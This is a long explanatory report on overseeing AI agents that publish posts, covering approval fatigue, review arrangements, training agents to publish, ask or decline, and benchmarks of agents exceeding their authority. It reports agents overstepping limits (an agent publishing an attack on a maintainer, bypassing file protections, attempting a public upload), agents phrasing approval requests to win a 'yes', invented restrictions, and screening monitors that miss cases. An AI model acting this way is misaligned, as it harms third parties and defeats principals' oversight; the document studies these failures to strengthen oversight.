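Software should fill in as much of the request as it can. An agent that has misread its instruction will probably misdescribe it too, so the software should copy the instruction from the original message and attach the draft and any linked page. It should also compare the published text with the text the principal approved. Correcting a spelling mistake after approval is harmless, but adding a paragraph requires a new request, since the principal approved a specific post.

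### Whether fuller requests help

Hossain and colleagues tested how much information an approval request should show. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent, and 20 people used each of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
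|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The share of bad actions that review catches, r in the decision rule, rose from 45% to 76%. Most of the gain came from showing people more facts. Stating the effect brought a further gain, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The fullest display took twice as long to read as the short description and led people to reject slightly more legitimate actions. Half the proposals were bad, so these reviewers had more reason to stay alert than a principal whose agent is usually right.

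The statement of effect didn't help reviewers with problems that passed through several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such actions whether they had the statement or the log. A post could have this kind of problem if it draws on a memory file that draws on a private conversation. The request should then show how the private detail got from the conversation into the post.

Naming the doubtful point matters because people rarely go looking for one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily found the fault when the code failed a visible check, but they fixed hidden faults that passed the checks in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the hidden fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes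 on the tasks where they found it and 5.8 on the others.

A warning may also wear off quickly. Participants caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The sample is small, and a blog post is easier to read than code. Still, a principal who corrects one post and then sees a good one may well approve the next bad one, so each request needs its own warning.

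### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests stop reading them properly, which researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Its users approved 97% of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and it arrives less often.

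Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own product. Neither point easily explains the lower refusal rate later in sessions, though people who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

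Some users give up on approving actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do, so the user couldn't make an informed choice.

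Fatigue also makes approval weaker evidence of what an operator wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If an operator answers "ok" five seconds after receiving a 1,100-word post, they can't have read it. The agent has permission, but very little evidence that the operator wants the post. Before publishing anything serious, it should ask a specific question that the operator can answer without reading the whole draft, such as "Are you happy for me to call Shambaugh insecure?"

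### Why asking less can protect more

Suppose an agent writes 100 posts, 10 of them bad, and asks its principal to review every one. At $5 per request, review costs $500. A principal who catches 90% of bad posts stops nine of them. If tiredness reduces that rate to 30%, review still costs $500 but the principal stops only three.

Suppose the agent asks only about the 20 posts that show the most warning signs, and that these include eight of the ten bad ones. If the shorter queue brings r back to 0.9, the principal stops about seven bad posts for $100. Since 0.9 is three times 0.3, the shorter queue only has to include more than a third of the bad posts for the principal to stop more of them than with the full queue.

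The decision rule treats each question separately, so it doesn't account for this effect. An unnecessary question costs $5 and also makes the principal slightly less likely to catch the next bad post. When the principal's chance of catching a problem is 90% (r = 0.9), asking about the post criticising matplotlib's policy is worth $72. At r = 0.05, about the rate for Anthropic's most tired testers, it is worth $4, less than the question costs. Asking about the attack on Shambaugh would still be worth $150 by the same calculation, but the principal would miss the problem 19 times out of 20, which is another reason to drop the attack.

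Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The agent had 125 possible actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When it referred all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest. These results follow from the assumptions about how the reviewer tires, so they aren't evidence of how fast real people tire. They do show that the best number of requests can be well below the maximum, even when many of the actions allowed without review are dangerous.

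Yan (2026) provides evidence against relying on shorter queues alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on those a model referred to it. The third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as sending or publishing information.

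The standing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but people using them blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people asked to approve every action and 54% for those who had the model's help. One unrequested action was a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Of the people asked about it, 21% approved it in the first group, 30% in the second and 48% in the third.

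Yan doesn't establish why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may also have been too few to tire anyone, in which case seeing fewer of them would have done little to improve people's attention. Either way, a principal who gets fewer requests needs to know that the agent has picked them out because something may be wrong.

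### Choosing a form of review

Principals have options between approving everything and approving nothing. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits in advance, planned work with their agents, watched the agents work and reviewed the results. For public statements, five arrangements are worth comparing.

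| Arrangement | Statements it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each post | Claims about named people, commitments, statements about safety | Attention falls as requests pile up. |
| Approval of a type of post | Release notes, answers that repeat a published policy | The principal may define the type too broadly. |
| A delay during which the principal can cancel | Routine posts that can wait a day | A principal who is away cancels nothing. |
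| A second model that screens drafts | Large numbers of replies to customers | The screen may misread the instruction too. |
| Sampling after publication | Low-risk remarks that are easy to correct | Readers see the mistake before the principal does. |

Approval of each post works best when such posts are rare. For a long piece, the agent can also ask about an outline first, so that an operator could reject "a post about the maintainer's motives" before the agent writes it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did less to improve people's ability to step in once a problem had appeared. The agent should still show the finished text, because an acceptable outline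 can turn into an unacceptable post. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

**Approving a type of post** saves the most effort, provided the principal decides something. In Yan's study, 114 of the 140 rules people set were "ask", which settled nothing in advance. People may find it easier to decide about examples than categories. The agent could show the appliance company three typical posts, name what they leave out, such as competitors and safety claims, and ask whether it may publish others like them. Approval for "posts about our products" would be too broad, since it would include recalls.

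An agent can use a delay only if the principal has agreed to it beforehand. The agent tells the principal what it will publish and when, then publishes unless the principal objects. If the principal opens half of the notices and catches 90% of the bad posts in those, the review catches 45% of bad posts (r = 0.45). That is enough for a weekly progress report but far too low for an accusation. The delay also lets the agent check for news again just before it publishes, which helps even if the principal never opens the notice.

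Claude Code's auto mode replaced most permission prompts with a second model that screens commands. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people refused 13.6%, and it did equally well in long sessions. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

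Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the screen. A quick filter that leaned towards blocking checked each action the standard rules hadn't already allowed, and the model then reasoned carefully about anything the filter flagged. The model was given the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision. A screen for posts could likewise be given the draft and the principal's instructions, but not the agent's reasons for wanting to publish.

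That version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user, for example, had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting the project's history. A screen for posts could make the same mistake with the instruction "blog frequently". It should therefore refer doubtful cases to the principal, and the agent shouldn't treat a pass as the principal's consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

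Sampling an agent's replies after publication can reveal a repeated mistake, though it can't stop a particular one. If 5% of the replies contain the same error and the principal reads 20 at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 contains it. That is useful for catching an agent that keeps misquoting a returns period, but it's a poor way to discover that the agent has been insulting people.

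A principal can combine these arrangements. The appliance company might delay ordinary product news by a day, read 20 replies to customers each week, and have a second model screen every reply. The agent would then ask the marketing director only about safety, named people and new promises. If that came to three requests a week, the director would have time to read them.

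## Training an agent to ask at the right times

Telling an agent when to ask doesn't ensure that it will. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had another model continue real coding sessions in the user's place. In some of these sessions, Kimi K3, one of the three agents they tested, kept bypassing the protection on a file even after a written rule forbade it. The other two stopped. An agent's training affects how it treats its instructions, so developers need to train agents to ask as well as tell them to.

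### Publish, ask or decline

The agent should publish a statement that its instruction covers, ask when a careful reader would be in real doubt, and decline when the statement is clearly outside the instruction or would be wrong to publish anyway. *MobileGrail* (2026), which trains safety checks for agents that operate phones, sets similar limits. Under its rules, an agent told to "do what Ella tells you" still needs specific permission to make a new transfer to Ella's account, and it may not send an abusive text message even if the user dictates it.

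Real doubt here means doubt about what the principal wants. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 scenarios for testing when agents ask, separates requests for permission from requests for a missing fact. Principals can always say what they want, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that asking people for facts they may not know uses up their time without settling anything. An agent that isn't sure its code is 36% faster should run the measurement again rather than ask its operator.

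Never asking and always asking are both poor policies. In DelegationBench, always acting agreed with the human labels 46.3% of the time, and always asking 47.7%. An agent that always asks wears out its principal, who then approves essays without reading them. Lim and Neo's audits found agents that asked too little. In one set, the simulated user only asked questions, such as "why is this slow?", and Kimi K3 treated them as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest model. Its developer, Moonshot, has speculated that training on long tasks made it too proactive. A blogging agent with this habit might respond to "why did they close our pull request?" by publishing an essay about it.

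### Building the training data

Each training record should contain the instruction, its age, any relevant later events, the proposed statement, and a label of "publish", "ask" or "decline". The most useful records come in pairs that differ in one fact, since the agent can get both right only by responding to that fact.

| What changes | First version | Second version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The company asked for product news last week. | It asked a year ago and has been silent since. | Publish, then ask |
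| Later event | The kettle is on sale. | The company recalled it yesterday. | Publish, then decline |
| Instruction | "Blog about your work." | "Blog about your work, and criticise project rules you disagree with." | Ask, then publish |
| Statement | The post reports that a maintainer closed the request. | It adds that he is insecure. | Publish, then decline |
| Audience | The agent sends its view of the policy to its operator. | It posts the same view on a public blog. | Send, then ask |

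Without such pairs, a model can score well by noticing alarming words. After looking at the DelegationBench scenarios, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule that agreed with the human labels 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models he tested did. But the rule's decision changed in only nine of the benchmark's 48 matched pairs. Some pairs should therefore change the wording and keep the label, such as two harmless posts headed "Killing the old parser" and "Removing the old parser".

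The audience pairs may be the most relevant to public statements. When Pochampally changed a scenario so that other people would see the result, the models' rates of acting changed by only −16.7 to +1.7 percentage points. When he changed the instruction so that it no longer asked for the action, every model's rate fell by at least 78 points. The audience result comes from only 12 pairs, built from three kinds of situation, but developers still shouldn't assume that a model is already more careful on a public blog than in a private note.

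It is hard to write a pair that differs in exactly one fact. Of the 24 DelegationBench pairs about stakes and reversibility, 13 also changed something else. Excluding those 13 reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent response to higher stakes from 41.7 points to 12.0. Someone other than the writer should check each pair before training begins.

Developers can produce many pairs automatically. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) started with questions that a model could answer by calling a software tool, then used another model to remove a detail the tool needed from each question, so that the right response became a follow-up question. A developer could similarly take an example in which a principal specifically requested a post and delete the sentence containing the request.

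### Who should label the examples

The principal is the obvious person to label a draft, but the principal's answer can mix whether they object to the draft with whether the agent had authority to publish it. A marketing director who rejects a joke about a competitor may be relying on a preference she never conveyed to the agent. Her answer shows that she objects, which the agent needs to predict when deciding whether to ask, but it doesn't show that the agent lacked authority.

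Collecting two labels for each draft is better than collecting one. The principal reads the whole draft and says whether they object. Separately, several careful readers who see only the agent's files and messages say whether the agent could reasonably think the principal wanted the statement. If the readers say yes but the principal objects, the principal should clarify the instruction, and the record becomes a good example of when to ask. Neither label identifies wrongful statements, because a principal may want to publish a libel, so someone independent of the principal should label those.

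The readers will often disagree. Three computer science students labelled the DelegationBench scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on 7. Their agreement on whether to act at all was 0.543, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students were also more lenient than the models. In 8 of the 12 scenarios where the user had not asked for the action, at least two of the three still thought the agent should go ahead.

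Developers should keep these splits instead of replacing them with the majority's answer. If one careful reader in three thinks an instruction doesn't cover a post, the doubt is real and "ask" is usually the right label. The exception is a split caused by a mistake, such as a reader missing the recall notice. A short discussion after the readers have labelled separately should reveal most of these mistakes.

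### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

None of the training experiments described here measured whether an agent got better at deciding what to say in public. DelegationBench includes scenarios about messaging and publishing, but it tests finished models rather than training them. The training results come from coding, shopping, phone commands and fictional ethical dilemmas, so they suggest methods to try but don't show how well those methods would work for a blog.

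*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) outlines the short history of training models on written principles. In 2022, researchers used Constitutional AI to train models to criticise and revise their own answers against a list of principles. In 2024, other researchers trained models to reason through a written safety specification before answering.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared ways of training a model to avoid misconduct. They tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when given the chance. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%.

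Examples less similar to the tests, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, matched the results of the largest set of direct examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Models trained on them also did better in a broader audit, whereas training on situations like the tests had mostly improved results on those tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Gains from the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

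For public statements, an advice example might have a press officer ask whether the instruction "handle replies" lets her answer a journalist about a recall. The answer would explain that her employer probably had customers in mind, and that a remark about a defect could be damaging and hard to correct. A direct example could show an agent cutting a paragraph about a maintainer's motives, because the operator asked for a record of work and the paragraph is a guess that could hurt the maintainer.

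Training on rules can also make an agent behave worse. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on constitutions written in different styles. After reinforcement learning, the version with bare rules took harmful actions in 6.5% of samples and the version with assigned rules in 9.6%, compared with 2.4% for the original model. A version that grounded the rules in values did so in 3.7%, not clearly different from the original. In one scenario, the bare-rules and assigned-rules versions forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, while the original declined. Of these training results, this is the closest to an unauthorised public statement.

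### Learning from examples and preferences

Supervised training shows a model the right response and adjusts the model to make that response more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, used this method to teach three small models to check permissions. They labelled users, documents and tools, and included three written steps before the answer in each training example: identifying the permission the request needed, identifying the permission the user had, and stating whether the two matched. In some examples the user had the right permission. In others the user had the wrong permission or none, and the correct response was to refuse.

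The trained models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests. They carried out authorised phone commands with 94.5% to 96.1% accuracy, about the same as models with ordinary training. When Li and colleagues inserted a false mismatch into any one of the written steps, one of the models went from never refusing to always refusing. However, one model scored about ten points lower than its ordinarily trained version on a test of general knowledge.

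"Blog frequently" comes with no permission labels, however, so an agent has to work out what the instruction covers. Chain-of-Authorization also teaches models only to answer or refuse, not to ask. DelegationBench suggests that interpreting a vague instruction is harder than following explicit rules. Three of the models it tested followed written rules with 97% to 100% accuracy but often disagreed with the human labels when the instruction was vague. Chain-of-Authorization's written steps could still be useful for posts. An agent could quote its instruction, list the claims in the draft that go beyond it, and then choose between publishing, asking and declining.

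Preference training shows a model a better and a worse response to the same situation. Ross and colleagues compared it with supervised training as a way to teach a model to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that no tool would help. A model scores higher on F1, their main measure, when it does well on every kind of response, including the rarer ones.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | F1 score | Correct tool calls | Calls to nonexistent tools |
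|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool training | 31.9 | 62.2% | 19% |
| With supervised examples of asking and declining | 49.4 | 57.5% | 7.0% |
| With preference training | 52.4 | 62.5% | 1.2% |

Supervised training taught the model to hold back, but also made it worse at calling tools when it should. Preference training avoided this, except in a smaller model, which still lost about four points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the preference data was larger and half of it came from a separate set designed to protect tool calling. Developers should probably train on similar preference data for posts, including many pairs in which publishing is better than asking an unnecessary question.

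### Practising on a simulated principal

An agent can give the right answer about a draft and still behave differently when it can publish. In DelegationBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when doing the same tasks with tools. All ten models asked less when acting. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but training should still include tasks where the agent has a working command to publish and nobody mentions permission.

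Reinforcement learning can provide this practice, with a second model playing the principal. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave an agent vague versions of coding and research tasks, while the simulated user had the precise versions. Besides the reward for completing the task, the agent earned 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required extra work from the user.

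After training, the agent asked questions about all the vague coding tasks, up from half, and seldom about the precise ones. Without the reward for good questions, it asked more and more questions that were hard to answer. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only task success, its interactions got worse during training.

Thirty-three people with programming experience also worked with the agents. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of the trained agent's sessions. They gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. Some complained that its questions were excessive or generic.

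When an agent asks can matter more than how often it asks. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on shopping and booking tasks and hid parts of what the user said. A prompt that made the agents ask five times as often after these gaps barely changed their success. Where a needed detail seemed to be missing, restoring it raised success by 11 points. Asking a single question at that moment recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the cases whose labels held up when checked. Asking after every gap recovered 12%.

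Direct bonuses for repairing gaps didn't work either, because different attempts usually earned the same bonus. Bao and colleagues got better results by having the agent write down what the task needed and what was missing, then comparing attempts that had reached the same situation. When users left a lot out, the agent succeeded on 76.8% of booking tasks, compared with 72.0% for the standard method. *SpeakRL* (2025) also reports that agents succeeded more often and had shorter conversations after being trained on when and what to ask.

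### A worked reward

Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for publishing an authorised post, −4 for an out-of-authority post, and 0.8 for asking. Let p be the chance that the instruction doesn't cover the post. Publishing is then worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p

If p is the chance that a post is outside the agent's authority, publishing has an expected score of 1 − 5p and asking scores 0.8, so asking is better when p exceeds 4%. If the penalty for an out-of-authority post is only 1 point, publishing has an expected score of 1 − 2p and the threshold rises to 10%. An agent trained with the smaller penalty will therefore accept more than twice the risk before it asks.

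This is the earlier decision rule in different units. Asking scores 0.2 points less than publishing an authorised post, and publishing an out-of-authority post scores 5 points less, so the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 5, or 4%. *PACT* (2026), a method for robots that assist people, also sets its threshold by dividing the penalty for asking by the penalty for an error. The agent doesn't have to calculate p for each post, because over many drafts the reward will train it to ask about the kinds of post that are out of authority more than 4% of the time.

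The developer still has to set a reward for declining, or the agent will ask about even obviously unauthorised drafts. The reward could be 0.9 for declining an unauthorised statement and 0 for declining an authorised one.

| p | Publish | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 95% | −3.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With these values, the agent should publish when p is below 4%, decline when it is above about 89%, and ask in between. Wrongful statements need a separate penalty that applies even if the principal approves. A single penalty of −4 is also too crude, because a misjudged joke gets the same penalty as an invented criminal record. If the penalty for the invented record were −99, the threshold for asking would fall to 0.2%.

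### How the training can go wrong

**Asking can become automatic.** The agent may end every draft with "OK to post?", including drafts about memory layout. The reward above encourages this. If 10% of drafts are outside the agent's authority, an agent that always publishes averages 0.5 points and one that always asks averages 0.8. An agent that could tell the drafts apart perfectly would average 0.99, but telling them apart is much harder to learn than always asking.

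A developer can counter this by including many authorised posts and reducing the reward for each further question in a day. If a question's reward falls to 0.5, for example, the agent should ask only when p exceeds 10%. The reward should also depend on whether the question was useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded questions according to how much the answer raised the model's estimate of the user's true goal. In their customer-service tests, this raised success by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps on average. When they instead had a model judge the quality of the questions, average success fell below that of an agent that asked no questions.

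An agent may also learn to **word its requests to win approval**. If it gets more reward for a "yes" than a "no", it does better by writing "Quick update on the closed request, fine to post?" than by mentioning the accusation of prejudice. The reward for a good question should therefore be the same whatever the answer. The developer can also have the simulated principal read the full draft after answering, and penalise the agent if this changes the answer. In the finished product, a separate program can write each request from the proposed action, as in *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026).

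**An agent can also learn the simulated principal's habits** instead of what real principals want. Deng and colleagues warn that if the simulated user is too helpful, the agent can earn rewards with generic questions, because the user reveals the goal anyway. They used a simulator that gave information only when asked specific, relevant questions. The problem might be harder to notice in a publishing agent. If the simulated principal objects whenever a draft contains a surname, the agent may learn to replace the surname with "the maintainer who closed our request", which still identifies the man.

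It should help to train the agent with several different simulated principals, including some who are terse, busy or slow to reply. The simulated user in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), for example, answers only when asked and never expands the original instruction. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators on real people's conversations, which may make the simulators less predictable. Sun and colleagues' agent kept nearly the same coding scores with four simulators it hadn't trained with. But with real people, it asked more questions that took effort to answer than the untrained agent did, so developers still need to test their agents with human principals.

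The last problem is **rewarding unauthorised posts that the principal approved afterwards only because they turned out well**. A marketing director may ratify an unauthorised joke because customers love it, but if the training data records the joke as an authorised post, the agent learns to risk posting without authority.

The effect can be large. Suppose principals later accept 70% of out-of-authority posts, and each accepted post earns 1 point instead of −4. An out-of-authority post then scores −0.5 on average, the expected score for publishing is 1 − 1.5p, and the threshold for asking rises from 4% to about 13%. The agent will publish posts that are up to about three times as likely to be out of authority, although its principals' instructions haven't changed.

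To prevent this, the people who label whether a post was authorised should see only the information the agent had when it published, not how others responded. This also keeps them from labelling an authorised post about a bug fix as unauthorised because it happened to start a quarrel.

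## Testing and auditing an agent's public statements

Training may make an agent more careful, but developers still need to know how often it publishes without authority. They can test this before release by giving it tasks with known limits, and principals can check its real posts afterwards. Most existing tests measure whether an agent finished its task or caused harm, so an agent could do well on them while posting things its principal never wanted.

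### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* introduced AuthorizationBench in October 2026 to measure whether agents stay within what their principals have authorised. Each task has a contract that contains the principal's instruction, criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the principal has not authorised. The agent receives the instruction but not the list.

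In one task, a programmer asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts a reply there from the programmer's account, including sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix. A test of task completion would count this as a success, but AuthorizationBench also counts it as a breach of authority. Posting would be a breach even if the code were harmless, because permission to consult a forum doesn't include permission to post on it.

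The researchers began with 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, which they found in news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They created another 242 tasks by changing the setting of a case, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They ran all 286 tasks with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

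Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in the same harness. The rate was 19.1% among runs where the agent completed its task, so completing the task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within the instruction.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but it had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will be more careful if it reasons longer before publishing.

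The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. The agent went beyond its authority in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious text to misdirect it, and in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, such as an urgent item next to the assigned work. The rejection of MJ Rathbun's pull request was also ordinary pressure, since there is no sign that anyone tricked the agent into attacking Shambaugh. A developer who tests only for resistance to attackers could miss failures that occur under ordinary pressure.

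Two of the benchmark's 14 kinds of pressure are especially relevant to standing instructions: an instruction with unclear scope, and an expired instruction that still seems to apply. The published results, including the appendices, don't include separate rates for either. An operator therefore can't use the 19.2% figure to predict how often an agent will misuse "blog about your work" after three months.

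### Whether asking prevents mistakes

Agents consulted the principal before completing the task in 31.8% of AuthorizationBench runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the estimated odds of an agent exceeding its authority were about 40% lower in runs where it consulted the principal (odds ratio 0.60). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

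This doesn't prove that asking prevented breaches, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may have limits that are easy to notice, which would make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to break them. The timing of the questions also makes the link between asking and breaches harder to interpret. Of the 313 runs with both a breach and a question, 214 had no question until after the first breach. In the other 99, the agent asked something beforehand and still committed a breach.

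In a better experiment, testers would run each task twice with the same agent, once with a command it can use to ask the principal and once without. They could also interrupt the agent just before it publishes, in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and have it send the draft for approval. The first test would show whether being able to ask changes what the agent publishes, and the second would show whether asking does.

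### What a five-minute run leaves out

AuthorizationBench stops each run after about five minutes or 35 turns. The agent MJ Rathbun was active for 59 hours in one stretch, and an operator may leave an agent running for months. A short run can include an old instruction in a memory file, but the agent being tested hasn't done the weeks of work that might bury the instruction or make it obsolete.

The principal is also unrealistically easy to deal with. A model plays the part from a script, approving whatever is within the instruction and refusing whatever is on the forbidden list. It never reverses a decision, approves a draft without reading it or replies "you respond, dont ask me". Asking the principal is therefore likely to work better in these tests than it would with MJ Rathbun's operator.

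Another limit is that the benchmark counts only the breaches listed for each task. Someone writing the list for the matplotlib task in January 2026 might have included promises to maintain the code, but probably not an essay about a volunteer's insecurities. Testers therefore need to read everything the agent publishes, as well as check for the mistakes they expected.

Benchmarks other than AuthorizationBench have these gaps too. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that current benchmarks don't evaluate whether an agent acted under a standing mandate.

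### A test for delayed statements

A longer test is feasible if the days are simulated. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents responsibility for insurance, housing, work and other matters in simulated worlds lasting 60 days. For most of the systems they tested, each day began with a new conversation, and the software carried over the agent's saved notes. Information and permissions changed during the simulation. Testers could use the same setup for an agent with a blog.

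The agent would get its instruction on day 0 and then do ordinary work. Later, something would happen that it might write about. Testers would vary five features of the situation.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Breadth of the instruction | "Write release notes" or "Blog about your work" |
| Age of the instruction | 1, 30 or 60 days |
| Intervening event | None, an irrelevant one, or one that would change the principal's wishes |
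| Audience | The principal alone, a project's forum or the general public |
| Person | The events involve nobody in particular, or a maintainer the agent could name |

These versions make 108 combinations. With ten different stories for each, testing one agent would take 1,080 runs, though a developer with a small budget could run a random selection of them.

The agent should have working commands for both publishing and asking the principal, and nothing in the test should hint at which to use. AuthorizationBench is a good model because its software doesn't block forbidden actions and the run continues after the task is complete, so testers can see what the agent does next. If the scenario involves a recalled kettle, the recall notice should be on the company's news page, where the agent will find it only by looking. In some runs, the principal should take a day to answer or never answer.

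Tests need to separate an instruction's age from the number of messages that follow it. If an operator gives an instruction and then says almost nothing for 60 days, the test is whether the agent recognises that the instruction may be stale. An instruction given yesterday and followed by 500 messages instead tests whether it survives compaction.

If the agent breaks a restriction, testers can repeat the run with the original wording restored just before the decision. Chen did something similar with GLM-5.1, which broke a rule in 60% of trials when a summary omitted the rule and in none when the same summary included it. If a blogging agent still publishes with the wording restored, it probably misread the instruction rather than lost it.

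Testers should also run the same situations with no restriction. When no rule forbade the action, Chen's models took it in only 47% of trials. In many of the other trials, a rule would have appeared to work even though it changed nothing.

Matched pairs are as useful for testing as for training. *SudoBench* contains 135 pairs of scenarios with identical prompts but different authorisation, so the agent should comply in one and refuse in the other. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Without information about who had authorised what, none of the ten models tested passed more than 16% of the pairs. With that information, the best passed between 67% and 73%. The delayed test could also score the kettle promotion before and after the recall as a pair.

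The test should also detect restrictions that the agent has invented. Zhang and colleagues judged invented restrictions to be the main cause of 18.9% of the failures they classified. One agent had recorded a rejected request in its notes as a requirement to wait for another document, and it was still waiting days later. Similarly, a blogging agent could stop thanking anyone by name after its operator removed one maintainer's name. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues corrected a note that wrongly banned contact with someone, and the agents resumed contact while still respecting genuine bans.

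### Counting missed posts and unnecessary questions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 posts, of which 50 are outside its authority. It asks about 40 of those and 190 others, and publishes the rest.

| | Outside its authority | Within its authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Published without asking | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The agent caught 80% of the out-of-authority posts, and 17% of its questions were needed. A developer should report both figures, because an agent could catch every out-of-authority post by asking about all 1,000 posts, but then only 5% of its questions would be needed.

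Overall accuracy is a poor measure. If each unnecessary question counts as a mistake, the agent in the table made the right choice 800 times. An agent that published everything would be right 950 times, but it would also publish all 50 posts it had no authority to make.

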